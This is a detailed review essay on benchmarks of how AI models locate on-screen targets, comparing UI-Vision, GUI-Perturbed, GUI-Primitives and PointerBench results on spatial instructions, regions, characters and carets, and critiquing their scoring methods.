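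In early 2026, *CUA-Suite*, a larger dataset that includes UI-Vision, reported that the top models scored near 60% on basic and functional instructions and called the spatial ones "stubbornly difficult". Overall averages have risen considerably since then. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* gives 66.9% for UI-Venus-2-27B and 70.0% for Qwen-UI-Agent-27B, but doesn't break the scores down by instruction type. Spatial accuracy has probably risen too, because if Qwen-UI-Agent-27B were no better than BiGrounder-4B on spatial instructions, it would need about 90% on the other two types to average 70%.

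### Drawing a box around a region

Layout grounding has 311 examples from 77 programs. In one from the drawing program Krita, the model must find the menu bar, described as the region with the main menu options, including file, edit and view. To make the examples, Nayak and colleagues gave the labelled boxes for each screen to a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which sorted them into groups and described each group. Each target is the rectangle that encloses a whole group, and team members checked each one.

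A single click can't show whether a model has found the edges of a region, so the model has to return a box. The main measure is intersection over union, or IoU. For a predicted box P and a true box T:

IoU = area of the overlap between P and T / total area covered by P and T together

IoU is 100% when the two boxes match exactly and 0% when they don't overlap. If a toolbar is 400 pixels wide and 100 high, and a model returns a 400-by-200 box that contains it, the overlap is 40,000 square pixels. The two boxes together cover 80,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 50%.

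The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an average IoU of 30.8%. The specialist grounder OS-Atlas-7B reached 28.2%, GPT-4o 20.0%, and two other specialists, CogAgent-9B and SeeClick, only 6.2% and 5.1%. GPT-4o therefore did much better than SeeClick at outlining regions, although SeeClick was better at clicking single elements. UI-Vision attributes this to the specialists' training, which mostly targets single elements and includes few examples of whole regions.

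These figures are average overlaps, so they aren't comparable with OSWorld-G's layout scores, which use the point-in-box rule. The edges of a region are also partly a matter of judgement, so a sensible box can lose points for including an extra button.

Nayak and colleagues also report precision and recall. Precision is normally the share of the predicted box that lies inside the true box, and recall is the share of the true box that the prediction covers. By these definitions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 67.8% precision and 36.9% recall would mean that its boxes tended to be too small. But they say the typical error of such models is a box that contains the region and is too large. The two labels may have been swapped, which would not change the IoU.

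When an instruction described a toolbox of widgets used to "design and build" interfaces, OS-Atlas-7B selected a single item labelled "Design". This error resembles the mistakes on OSWorld-G in which a model followed the wrong words.

### Choosing the next action, and dragging

The action-prediction test has 3,191 steps from 442 tasks. At each step, the model has to choose what to do and where. A click is correct if it lands no farther from the recorded position than the average size of a target box. For a drag, both the start and the end have to be that close.

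| Model | Correct clicks and moves | Correct drags | Share of clicks and moves, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 19.7% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.8% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The general models had more trouble finding the right place than choosing what to do. GPT-4o got 3.3% of clicks and moves right without seeing the screen, barely less than with a screenshot. When it described the action in words and the specialist grounder UGround-v1 chose the position, its score rose from 4.4% to 26.7%. With the same setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 26.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 25.0%.

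No model got more than 3.1% of drags right, and the small specialist model ShowUI-2B never produced a drag. Nayak and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data consists mainly of website tasks, which rarely involve dragging.

Another explanation is that a drag requires two accurate positions. If a model places each end as accurately as it places a click, and the errors at the two ends are independent, its success rate on drags should be the square of its success rate on clicks. The last column of the table gives this squared rate, which is close to the actual drag score for the two models that click best. Poor accuracy on single positions would therefore be enough to explain their low drag scores, without any special weakness in dragging.

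The test may also understate how often the models' drags would have worked. It accepts only the action that one annotator recorded, so selecting the same text from right to left, for example, would count as an error.

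## Two controlled experiments on spatial instructions

UI-Vision's spatial instructions have different targets from its basic ones, so the targets could cause part of the gap. Two experiments from 2026 control for this. GUI-Perturbed keeps the target fixed and changes only the description. GUI-Primitives keeps the screen and a landmark fixed and changes the spatial relation, so the correct answer changes too.

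### GUI-Perturbed: one target, two descriptions

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) took 390 single steps from saved pages in Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. Each step has one correct element, and a program wrote two instructions for each step. The direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". For the spatial instruction, the program finds the interactive element nearest to the target, determines which side of it the target is on, and fills in a template such as "Click on the button above 'Email'".

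The team rendered each page in four versions: the original, one with a random visual style and reordered buttons, one at 70% browser zoom, and one with smaller text. With two instructions per version, this gives 3,120 test items. The team checked every step by hand and kept it only if all four versions passed.

They tested three related models with 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the base model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the same model after extensive training on screens, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5 after further training. The table averages each model's results with and without written reasoning.

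| Model | Target named | Target located by a landmark | Named, 70% zoom | Located, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |

Scores are between 27 and 56 points lower when the instruction describes where the target is instead of naming it. Both instructions for a step use the same screenshot and the same target box, so a small target or a badly drawn box would affect both scores. UI-TARS-1.5 hit 91% of these targets when the instruction named them, so it was able to click on most of them.

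The two-step calculation used for UI-Vision gives a rough idea of where the models fail. If landmarks are as easy to find as named targets, UI-TARS-1.5 fails to find the landmark in about 9 cases out of 100, and finds it but misses the target in about 56. The main obstacle on these ordinary web pages is getting from the landmark to the target, whereas on UI-Vision's crowded professional software it was finding the landmark.

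UI-TARS-1.5 is better than its base model at finding named targets but 10 points worse at following spatial instructions. Its training on screens therefore improved only the first ability, which fits the UI-Vision results for Phi-Ground. GTA1, which adds reinforcement learning on clicks, does best on both.

Written reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap from 63.3 to 48.7 points but made GTA1 worse. In one error that Wang and colleagues describe, the instruction was to click the link to the left of "Side effects". The model correctly wrote that this link was "Interactions", but then clicked a link on the right.

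### Are the spatial instructions ambiguous?

"The button above 'Email'" could fit more than one button. The landmark, "Email", is the element nearest to the target, but another element may be even closer to the landmark. Suppose the target is 50 pixels above "Email" and 20 to the left, and another button is 38 pixels above it and 35 to the right. "Email" is still the element nearest to the target, but the other button is also above "Email" and slightly closer to it, so a person could reasonably click either.

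The manual check should have removed some of these cases, since it required each instruction to be unambiguous. But the details listed under that criterion (matching text, matching element type and no duplicate targets) suit direct instructions better than spatial ones.

For *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write many descriptions of each element. Descriptions that relied only on relative position, such as an icon "between list and sidebar", often fitted several elements. The team added visual details to the ambiguous ones and reviewed the results by hand. The final set has 1,712 instructions for 100 elements in Windows screenshots, or about 17 per element.

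Ambiguity can't explain most of the fall for UI-TARS-1.5. Given the same instructions, GTA1 hit 65.8% of the targets and UI-TARS-1.5 hit 35.0%, so on at least 31% of the instructions (about 120 of 390), GTA1 found the intended element and UI-TARS-1.5 did not. Ambiguity could explain a much larger share of GTA1's 27-point fall, but nobody has published a count of the ambiguous items.

The effect also appears in the cleaned-up Windows set, although it is smaller. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed 20.6% of the time across the varied descriptions, but 2.5% when Jandial and colleagues used only the clearest description and introduced synonyms, paraphrases and spelling errors. So rewording hardly matters as long as the instruction identifies the element in the same way. The models did worst when a description gave only a position. The 20.6% isn't directly comparable with the 65% miss rate on GUI-Perturbed,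 because many of the Windows descriptions include visual cues and the team favoured large, clearly visible elements.

### Zoom and retraining

At 70% zoom, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. The drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons, compared with one for the new visual styles and none for the smaller text. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had memorized absolute positions, and report that some clicks landed where the target would have been at full size.

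A simpler explanation is that zooming out shrinks the targets to 49% of their original area. Zooming changes size and position together, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. UI-TARS-1.5 also lost 6.2 points on named targets and 5.4 on spatial ones, so the harm isn't specific to spatial instructions.

The new visual styles barely changed the average scores, but in about 15% of cases they changed whether the model was right. Nearly as many answers became correct as became wrong, so a model's average score can look stable while its answer to a particular instruction depends on the colour scheme.

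The team then tried to improve UI-TARS-1.5 by training it on up to 25,000 examples from the same generator. Its accuracy on the original pages, averaged over both instruction types, fell from 63.3% to between 61.4% and 63.1%. The longest training run on the largest set also lowered its score on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2 by about 6 points. Training on a further 25,000 examples from five existing datasets gave no better results.

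This is weak evidence about training in general. The method, LoRA, freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, here 0.042% of the total. The training sets also differed in their visual changes, size and source, so the experiment didn't test whether more spatial instructions would help.

### GUI-Primitives: one landmark, two relations

*GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) uses paired instructions. Each pair has the same screenshot and landmark but a different spatial relation, such as "left of" and "right of", so the correct element changes. A model that always clicks the most prominent element can get at most one of the two right. In about half of the pairs, the verb or another word also changes, so those pairs do not isolate the effect of the relation.

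The test has 994 instructions, 142 for each of seven relations. Of these, 290 use screenshots from UI-Vision. The other 704 use artificial screens drawn by a program, which was the only practical way to make clean examples of some relations.

The test included nineteen models. Most are general models, and OS-Atlas-Base-7B is the only specialist grounder. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 31.3% overall and 32.4% on a subset of 185 human-checked instructions. GPT-5 scored 26.5% overall and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 22.0%. The five best models scored 80 to 83% on instructions about an item's place in a list, which raises their averages considerably. On the other six relations, Opus 4.7 averaged only about 23%.

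The five human annotators chose correctly 96.9% of the time, but their task was much easier than the models'. They saw the two candidate boxes and picked one, so guessing would have given them 50%, while the models had to find a point on the whole screen. The 65-point difference between people and the best model is therefore weak evidence of how well either understands spatial relations.

### What the missed clicks hit

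For a fairer comparison, Jahin and Parvez sorted all the models' answers by where the click landed. The last column below gives the share of clicks that landed in the correct box, counting only those that landed in one of the two candidate boxes.

| Relation | Contrast | Clicks in neither candidate | Correct among clicks in a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | Left of / right of | 83.2% | 90.3% |
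| Vertical position | Above / below | 79.2% | 90.4% |
| Proximity | Nearest / farthest | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| List order | Counted from the top / from the bottom | 60.3% | 82.0% |
| Alignment | Same row / same column | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Occlusion | Fully visible / partly hidden | 88.1% | 55.4% |
| Containment | Element inside a panel / panel around an element | 91.9% | 54.8% |

Between 60 and 92% of the clicks hit neither candidate. When a click did hit a candidate, it was the correct one 82 to 90% of the time for four of the relations. Opus 4.7 hit a candidate on 62 of the 185 checked items and chose correctly on 60 of those 62 (96.8%), nearly the same as the human rate.

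For containment and occlusion, the choice was close to chance, although both relations appear only on artificial screens. The alignment figure is unreliable because it falls from 73% to 53% when clicks near a candidate are also counted, and Jahin and Parvez decline to interpret it.

They conclude that most failures come from not locating the candidates, and that misunderstanding the relation plays a smaller part. But a click in neither box can also be a failure to use the relation. A model that is told to click the button above "Replace" and clicks "Replace" itself has found the landmark but not used the relation. Clicks on or near the landmark make up 28% of Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's on the relations where Jahin and Parvez counted them. Some of these may be near misses on a neighbouring target, because the count includes a margin around the landmark.

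In 25% of the failed pairs for Opus 4.7 and 37% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model clicked almost the same place for both instructions, so the relation made practically no difference to its answer.

The figures of 82 to 90% are also likely to overstate the models' ability, because they leave out most of the answers and the clicks that did hit a candidate probably came disproportionately from easier items. They support the claim that models often use the relation correctly once they are in the right area, but not that the models would have chosen correctly on the items where they hit neither box.

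### Marking the two candidates

In another test, Jahin and Parvez drew a numbered mark on each of the two candidates and asked for a number instead of a position. This removes the need to search the screen.

| Model | Clicking without marks | Choosing between two marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

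Three of the four models gained 35 to 57 points, and Opus 4.7's 9-point gain was not statistically significant. A model that picks a mark at random scores 50%, so these gains are less impressive than they look. OS-Atlas did no better than chance, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only a little better. Only GPT-5's 87% is good evidence that a model understood most of the relations.

Opus 4.7's score of 40% is worse than guessing, and hard to reconcile with its 96.8% when its own clicks hit a candidate. The marks may have confused it, or it may not always have returned a usable number. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the list questions also fell when marks were added, by 32 points from 81%. Low scores with marks are therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't understand the relation.

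Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about the relation before clicking added only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Jahin and Parvez report that the model named the relation correctly and then gave the wrong coordinates, much like the "Side effects" error on GUI-Perturbed.

### Could the test itself explain the low scores?

The models did better on the artificial screens than on real ones, so the artificial screens don't explain the low average. The median target covers 0.05% of the image on real screens and 1.3% on artificial ones. On a typical UI-Vision screenshot, 0.05% is a square about 31 pixels wide. Claude Haiku 4.5, OS-Atlas and several others hit none of the real targets. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 hit about 11% between them, calculated from the published counts.

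That is low but consistent with the 2025 UI-Vision results, where general models missed most targets no matter how the instruction described them.

The artificial screens make the scores harder to interpret because they share a fixed layout, with a toolbar at the top, a list on the left and a grid in the middle, so a model can sometimes guess where an answer will be. When Jahin and Parvez swapped each screenshot for one from another item with the same relation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 14.8%, about two thirds of its normal 22.0%.

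They also argue that most errors on the artificial screens were slight misses. Their evidence is that the models they list scored 62 to 76% on these screens under a looser rule, which accepts any click within two target diagonals of the target's centre. But for a square target, the accepted circle has about 25 times the target's area. For a typical artificial target, that circle is a third of the screen's area. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 62% under this rule, even though it answered (0, 0), the corner of the screen, on 46% of all items.

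Image resizing is a more serious concern for some models. Jahin and Parvez shrank large screenshots to at most 1,500 pixels on the longer side before sending them to the commercial models. For a typical UI-Vision screenshot, this reduces a 31-pixel target to about 25 pixels, which makes it harder to see but still visible.

Errors in converting coordinates could lower scores more. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives a limit of 1.15 megapixels for the Claude 4.6 models. A UI-Vision screenshot shrunk to 1500 by 838 pixels has 1.26 megapixels, so the service shrinks it again, by about 4%. According to Anthropic, Claude's coordinates refer to this final image. If the testing software doesn't correct for the second reduction, a click aimed at the middle of the original screen lands about 40 pixels too far left, enough to miss a 31-pixel target. Jahin and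 Parvez describe a check for further resizing mainly for OpenAI's models, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 22.2% may be too low.

This error can't explain the best result, because Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 3.75 megapixels. But shrinking the images removed detail that it could have used. An earlier coordinate error shows how easily such a problem can look like a failure of spatial reasoning. GPT-5 seemed to ignore the relation in 41% of its failed pairs before Jahin and Parvez corrected the scale of its answers, and in 24% afterwards.

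### The correlation with ScreenSpot-Pro

Jahin and Parvez also ran ScreenSpot-Pro on ten of the models. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relationship). With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.98. Dropping either the strongest or the weakest model makes the correlation statistically insignificant.

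Even a firm correlation would not show that spatial skill causes success on ScreenSpot-Pro, because both tests require a model to find small targets on a screen and stronger models tend to be better at most visual tasks. Jahin and Parvez found no reliable link between particular relations and ScreenSpot-Pro scores, and they claim only the overall association.

### Understanding the relation or finding the place

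Much of the apparent disagreement between the two experiments comes from their different screens. On GUI-Perturbed, models can find named elements but fail when they have to use a relation. A 7-billion-parameter model hits elements on these web pages about nine times out of ten when it knows their names, so the relation is the main source of extra difficulty. On GUI-Primitives, the main problem seems to be finding the candidates at all. Its UI-Vision screens have tiny targets that general models often miss even with a name, so few answers test whether the models can use the relation.

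Knowing what "left" means is probably not the main obstacle for stronger models. GPT-5 chose the correct one of two marks 87% of the time. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base of all three GUI-Perturbed models, on 614 simple photos. Asked how one object was positioned relative to another, with four possible answers, the model was right 96.1% of the time.

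The same study suggests that judging a spatial relation and locating an object are partly separate abilities. Liu and colleagues replaced the visual tokens covering one object with an average token that carried no information about the image. The model's success rate at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on the spatial relation fell only to 94.8%. The surrounding tokens still indicated roughly where the object had been, which was enough to tell left from right.

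Following a spatial instruction to click is harder than answering these photo questions. In the photos, the model is given both objects and has to name the relation between them. On a screen, it is given one element and the relation, and has to find the other element among dozens and give its precise position. A model that can identify B as left of A may therefore still fail to find B when it starts from A.

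The two tests also gave opposite results for "left" and "right", which is evidence against models simply misunderstanding one of the words. On GUI-Primitives, 15 of the 19 models did better with "left of" than with "right of", and the average gap was 17 points. On GUI-Perturbed, the three models did better with "right" than with "left". Differences in where the targets sit on the screen are a more likely cause, although the two tests also used different models and prompts.

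Models seem to understand the spatial relation but fail to use it when searching the screen. This would explain why they click the landmark itself, give nearly the same answer to opposite instructions, or name the right link and then click the wrong one. We can't tell from GUI-Primitives how common this failure is, because it has no version that names the same targets directly. Some of the clicks that hit neither candidate might have missed even with the target named.

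## PointerBench: from whole words down to single characters

OSWorld-G groups caret placement with much larger targets, such as search bars, so its scores don't show how accuracy changes as the target shrinks from a word to a letter. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) scored words, characters and carets separately. Models that usually hit a labelled button were much less reliable at hitting one letter, or a gap beside a word, in a document.

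The test came out in October 2026. All four authors were at Warmwind AG, one of them as an intern from Sapienza University of Rome. Warmwind develops software that does routine office work by operating programs on the screen, according to Nemitz's *warmwind exits stealth mode with 1.5 million euros seed* (2025). The company could gain from showing that other firms' models are imprecise, but no Warmwind model appears in the comparison, and the team released the test data and scoring code so that others can repeat the test.

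### Three sets of generated screens

PointerBench has 1,500 items in three suites of 500. Each item is a screenshot of 1024 by 768 pixels with one instruction.

| Suite | Screens | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Sheets | Spreadsheets | 170 cells, 116 edges and resize handles, 60 cells or rows given by relative position, 59 headers, 56 coloured cells or regions, 39 cell corners |
| Text | Documents in six languages | 187 caret positions, 134 regions, 112 words, 27 characters, 23 punctuation marks, 17 pieces of interface text |
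| Pro | 100 professional applications | 190 icons, 154 text elements, 156 other controls, such as sliders and tabs |

A program drew the spreadsheets and documents, so the exact position of every line and letter is known. This avoids the badly placed boxes that Zhou and colleagues found in OSWorld-G. The application screens come from a larger collection of generated interfaces, with five items for each application.

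The small screenshots also avoid the image shrinking that complicated GUI-Primitives. According to Jahin and Parvez, OpenAI's service shrinks images to about 1,024 pixels on the longer side, and Anthropic's to at most 1,568. A PointerBench screenshot should therefore reach either company's models at its original size. But the test can't measure how the models perform on larger screens, where a letter takes up a smaller share of the image.

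For most items the model returns a point, and the usual point-in-box rule applies. For the 134 region items, it has to draw a box around a piece of text, such as a paragraph or a field on an invoice. The answer is correct if the box covers at least 90% of the target and at least 70% of the box lies inside the target (its precision). For a word 60 pixels wide and 16 high, a box with a two-pixel margin on every side has a precision of 75% and passes, but one with a three-pixel margin has a precision of 66% and fails. A box that cuts seven pixels off one end of the word also fails, because it covers only 88% of the target.

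### Scores on the three suites

| Model | Sheets | Text | Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% | 59.3% |
| GTA1-32B | 65.0% | 29.6% | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2% | 25.8% | 73.6% | 54.5% |

The first three rows are the best of 37 general models, and the last three are the best of 39 set-ups that Sacco and colleagues class as specialists. MVP (multi-view prediction) combines a model's answers from several views of the same screenshot.

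The three leading general models are within 1.2 points of each other on spreadsheets and on applications, but Fable 5 and Sol are 16 points apart on documents. The specialists are within about 10 points of the leaders on applications, which resemble the screens in most grounding benchmarks. They are about 30 points behind on spreadsheets and further behind on documents.

Part of the specialists' deficit on documents comes from the answer format. Most of them can only return a point, which scores zero on all 134 region items. On the other 366 document items, Fable 5 hits 74.6% and Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP hits 46.4%, so the gap between them is 28 points, down from 36 on all document items. Learning to output a box is evidently only a small part of the problem, since the two box-returning specialists with published region scores, GUI-G2-7B and UI-Venus-Ground-7B, got 12.7% and 11.2% of the regions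 right.

Newer models do far better. GPT-5 scored 13.6% on documents, GPT-5.5 scored 31.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.2% and Opus 5 scored 63.2%. The published PointerBench results don't include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model. Astra missed 7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 23% for Sol, so it can probably place a caret more accurately than Sol.

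The generated screens could make the scores too high, since the models in GUI-Primitives did much better on artificial screens than on real ones. There is little sign of this for applications, where Fable 5 scores 82.4% on the generated screens and 87.3% on the real professional software in ScreenSpot-Pro, while Sol scores 82.0% and 76.9%. No similar comparison exists for documents, and real ones often contain clutter such as comments and spelling marks that could make a letter harder to find.

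### From words to characters and carets

In the application suite, text is the easiest kind of target and icons are the hardest. Fable 5, Opus 5, Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna hit 89 to 93% of the text elements, 81 to 86% of the other controls and 70 to 75% of the icons. Icons make up 38% of the items but 57% of these models' errors. Some of those errors may be harmless clicks on an icon's label, which count as misses because the instructions ask for the icon itself.

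In documents every target is text or a place within text, and accuracy depends heavily on what the model has to hit.

| Model | Word | Character | Punctuation | Caret | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 70.4% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.9% | 51.9% | 39.1% | 62.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.8% | 48.1% | 56.5% | 51.9% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | 69.6% | 18.5% | 43.5% | 34.2% | 0.0% |
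| GTA1-32B | 70.5% | 11.1% | 39.1% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 52.7% | 11.1% | 26.1% | 25.7% | 0.0% |

All six do much better on words than on characters or carets. The caret results are more reliable than the character results because they come from 187 items rather than 27. Fable 5's accuracy is 25.5 points lower on carets than on words, with a margin of error of about 9 points. It is 19.8 points lower on characters than on words, but that margin is about 18 points, so the true difference could be very small or nearly twice as large. The small character sample matters less for the specialists because their drops are so large. Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP drops 51 points from words to characters, with a margin of about 17.

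It isn't clear whether carets are harder than characters. Fable 5 did worse on carets, but the other five models in the table did better on them. One reason for the higher scores is that the caret category includes some easy positions, such as the start of a line or the end of a paragraph, which models hit fairly reliably. When the caret had to go directly before, after or between words, no general model exceeded 50% and the specialists stayed below 24%. An agent needs these positions to edit a sentence, so the overall caret scores somewhat overstate how well the models can place a cursor for editing.

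To click a letter, a model has to find the word that contains it and then the right place inside that word. If the words containing the letters are as easy to find as the 112 word targets, Fable 5 would fail to find the word in about 10 of 100 cases, and find it but miss the letter in about 20. GTA1-32B would fail to find the word in about 30 cases and miss only the letter in about 59, so on this estimate the specialist's main weakness is locating the letter once it has found the word.

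The specialists' character scores of 11 to 19% are close to what a model would get by clicking the middle of the right word every time. In a seven-letter word, that click would land on a randomly chosen target letter one time in seven, or 14%. These models may treat "click the second 'e' in this word" as an instruction to click the word, much as models on GUI-Primitives often clicked the landmark instead of its neighbour. With only 3 to 5 correct answers out of 27, the match could also be a coincidence. Sacco and colleagues have released the models' answers to each item, so someone could check where the missed clicks landed.

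The region items give clearer evidence that finding text and marking its limits are separate problems. Fable 5 chose the wrong piece of text in 1.5% of cases, and Opus 5 and Sol did so in 3.0%. In nearly all their other errors, they found the right text but misplaced the box's edges. Fable 5 and Opus 5 mostly drew boxes that were too large, while Sol cut off part of the text in 40% of cases. The scoring rule allows some extra margin but little clipping, which contributes to Sol's low score. An agent selecting text in a real document would usually drag from one of these edges to the other.

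Language doesn't explain the low scores on documents. Half the items are in English and half in German, French, Spanish, Italian or Dutch, and Fable 5 scored 69.6% on both halves. Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the other languages than on English.

Earlier tests of text recognition show a similar pattern. In *OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 61.2 out of 100 for recognizing text in English-language images, 26.7 for locating it, and 0 for listing the text together with its positions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of several specialist grounders, scored 68.8, 25.7 and 1.2 on the same tasks. The three tasks have different scoring rules, so the sizes of these gaps mean little, but all 18 models in the comparison scored lower on locating text than on recognizing it.

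Accuracy also falls as the target shrinks from a block of text to a single word. In *PositionOCR*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared systems on 4,250 items that require drawing a box around text in a document. DOGE, a multimodal model with 8 billion parameters, found 95.4% of the blocks, 84.1% of the lines and 74.7% of the words. The team's own system, which uses a small component trained to find individual words to locate text, did better on words (84.0%) than on blocks (76.5%). So accuracy on small pieces of text depends at least partly on what a model has learned to locate.

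PointerBench allows only one answer, based on a still image, and Sacco and colleagues report no human score. People place a caret by watching the pointer move towards the gap and correcting it on the way. Some would surely miss if they had to give the coordinates from a screenshot. The test measures how precise a single prediction is, which matters for agents that click without checking the result.

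### Thin borders that models do hit

The leading models hit most of the lines between spreadsheet columns, which are only 1 to 3 pixels wide, so narrow targets are not always hard.

| Target | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and handles | 91.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| Corners | 97.4% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 89.7% |
| Relative position | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
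| Cells | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| Headers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

Opus 5 hit 114 of the 116 edges and handles but only 117 of the 187 carets. Seven of Fable 5's ten edge misses were on row-resize handles, where it scored 78.1%.

A border is probably easier to locate than a caret position because it is a visible line in a regular grid, and the row and column labels show which line it is. The gap between two letters is unmarked, so the model has to infer its position from the shapes on either side. Sacco and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the scores show that leading models can be accurate to within a few pixels.

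Specialist models are much worse at hitting the same lines. UI-Venus-2-9B hit 89 to 100% of the cells and headers, depending on the type, but only 32 to 56% of the borders and resize handles.

The contrast is even larger for the spatial instructions in the spreadsheets. The four general models got 95 to 98% of the relative-position items right, far above any spatial score on UI-Vision, while UI-Venus-2-9B got 3.0% right, or 1 of 33. On a grid, a model can turn a spatial instruction into a cell name. If the target is two columns to the right of B4 and one row down, the model can work out that this is D5 and then look for D5. It can't do this with the button to the left of "Cancel", because the instruction doesn't give enough information to work out the button's name. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the models can follow spatial instructions on ordinary screens.

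### How much of the difference is size?

Document targets are the smallest in the test, with a median area of 0.0286% of the screen, compared with 0.129% in applications and 0.215% in spreadsheets. Squares with these areas would be about 15, 32 and 41 pixels wide, respectively.

Sacco and colleagues divided the targets into quarters by area. Across the models and suites they evaluated, accuracy was on average 10.7 points higher on the largest quarter than on the smallest. The gap could be larger for capable models, because the average may include weak models that lower it. Of the 37 general models, 22 averaged 10.2% or less over the three suites, and a model that misses nearly every target can't do much better on large targets than on small ones.

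Even so, size leaves much unexplained. A border 80 pixels long and 3 wide covers 240 square pixels, about as many as the median document target (225), yet the leading models are far better at hitting borders. Punctuation marks are usually smaller than letters, but five of the six models in the document table did better on punctuation. That pattern is only suggestive, because there are just 23 punctuation items and 27 character items. A possible explanation is that targets at the end of a word are easier to hit than targets in the middle.

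Area is also a poor measure of difficulty for long, thin targets. A click on a border can land anywhere along its length but has to be accurate to a few pixels across its width. The target's shorter side would be a better measure of the required precision.

### Reasoning before the click

The leading models wrote out reasoning before answering, and this made a large difference for several of them. Five models ran both without reasoning and with a medium amount. The table shows three of them and leaves out Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6 Flash, which averaged under 10% at both settings.

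| Model | Sheets | Text | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.8% → 92.0% | 27.2% → 46.6% | 68.8% → 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.6% → 97.8% | 40.0% → 53.4% | 76.8% → 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% → 88.8% | 45.8% → 49.0% | 77.4% → 78.8% |

All three gained least on applications. Reasoning can help a model count columns or letters, but it may be less useful for recognizing an icon. That would also fit Luna's 33-point gain on spreadsheets, though there is no breakdown of which spreadsheet items improved.

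Most of the benefit for the two OpenAI models came from a small amount of reasoning. At the low setting, Luna corrected 337 of its earlier errors and introduced 49 new ones. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse at the low setting than with no reasoning, correcting 22 errors and introducing 49, but improved at medium. Fable 5 had no setting without reasoning, and gained 1.4 points on average from low to medium.

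In older experiments, reasoning could lower accuracy. The grounder in *GUI-G²* (2025) scored 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 when it answered directly and 88.7% when it reasoned first, and the paper concluded that grounding is fundamentally a matter of perception. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that when instructions are direct, reasoning can make a model miss a target it would otherwise have found. These results are compatible with PointerBench's. Most ScreenSpot-v2 instructions describe an ordinary control and require little reasoning, whereas "place the caret after the third word" requires counting. A small grounder trained to return a position may also have learned little about how to use its reasoning, while the GPT-5.6 models evidently can use theirs.

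The results for OpenAI's Pro versions seem to contradict this, since GPT-5.6 Sol Pro averaged 65.3%, well below Sol's 77.7%, but the comparison may be unreliable. At the low and medium settings, the testers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) and counted answers that ran out of space as wrong, which would penalize a model that reasons at length. The Pro models may also have been tested on only 50 items instead of the full 500, because all nine of their scores are even whole numbers, such as 92, 32 and 72. Scores on 50 items are always even whole percentages, while scores on 500 rarely all are.

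### Right places in the wrong coordinate frame

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% on average. Sacco and colleagues had told every general model to answer in pixels, but Gemini mostly gave coordinates on a grid from 0 to 1000. When they converted its answers to pixels, its score rose to 78.1%, slightly above Sol's.

| Model | As scored | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.1% | 78.1% |
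| Qwen3.8 Max | 2.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 1.5% | 31.9% |

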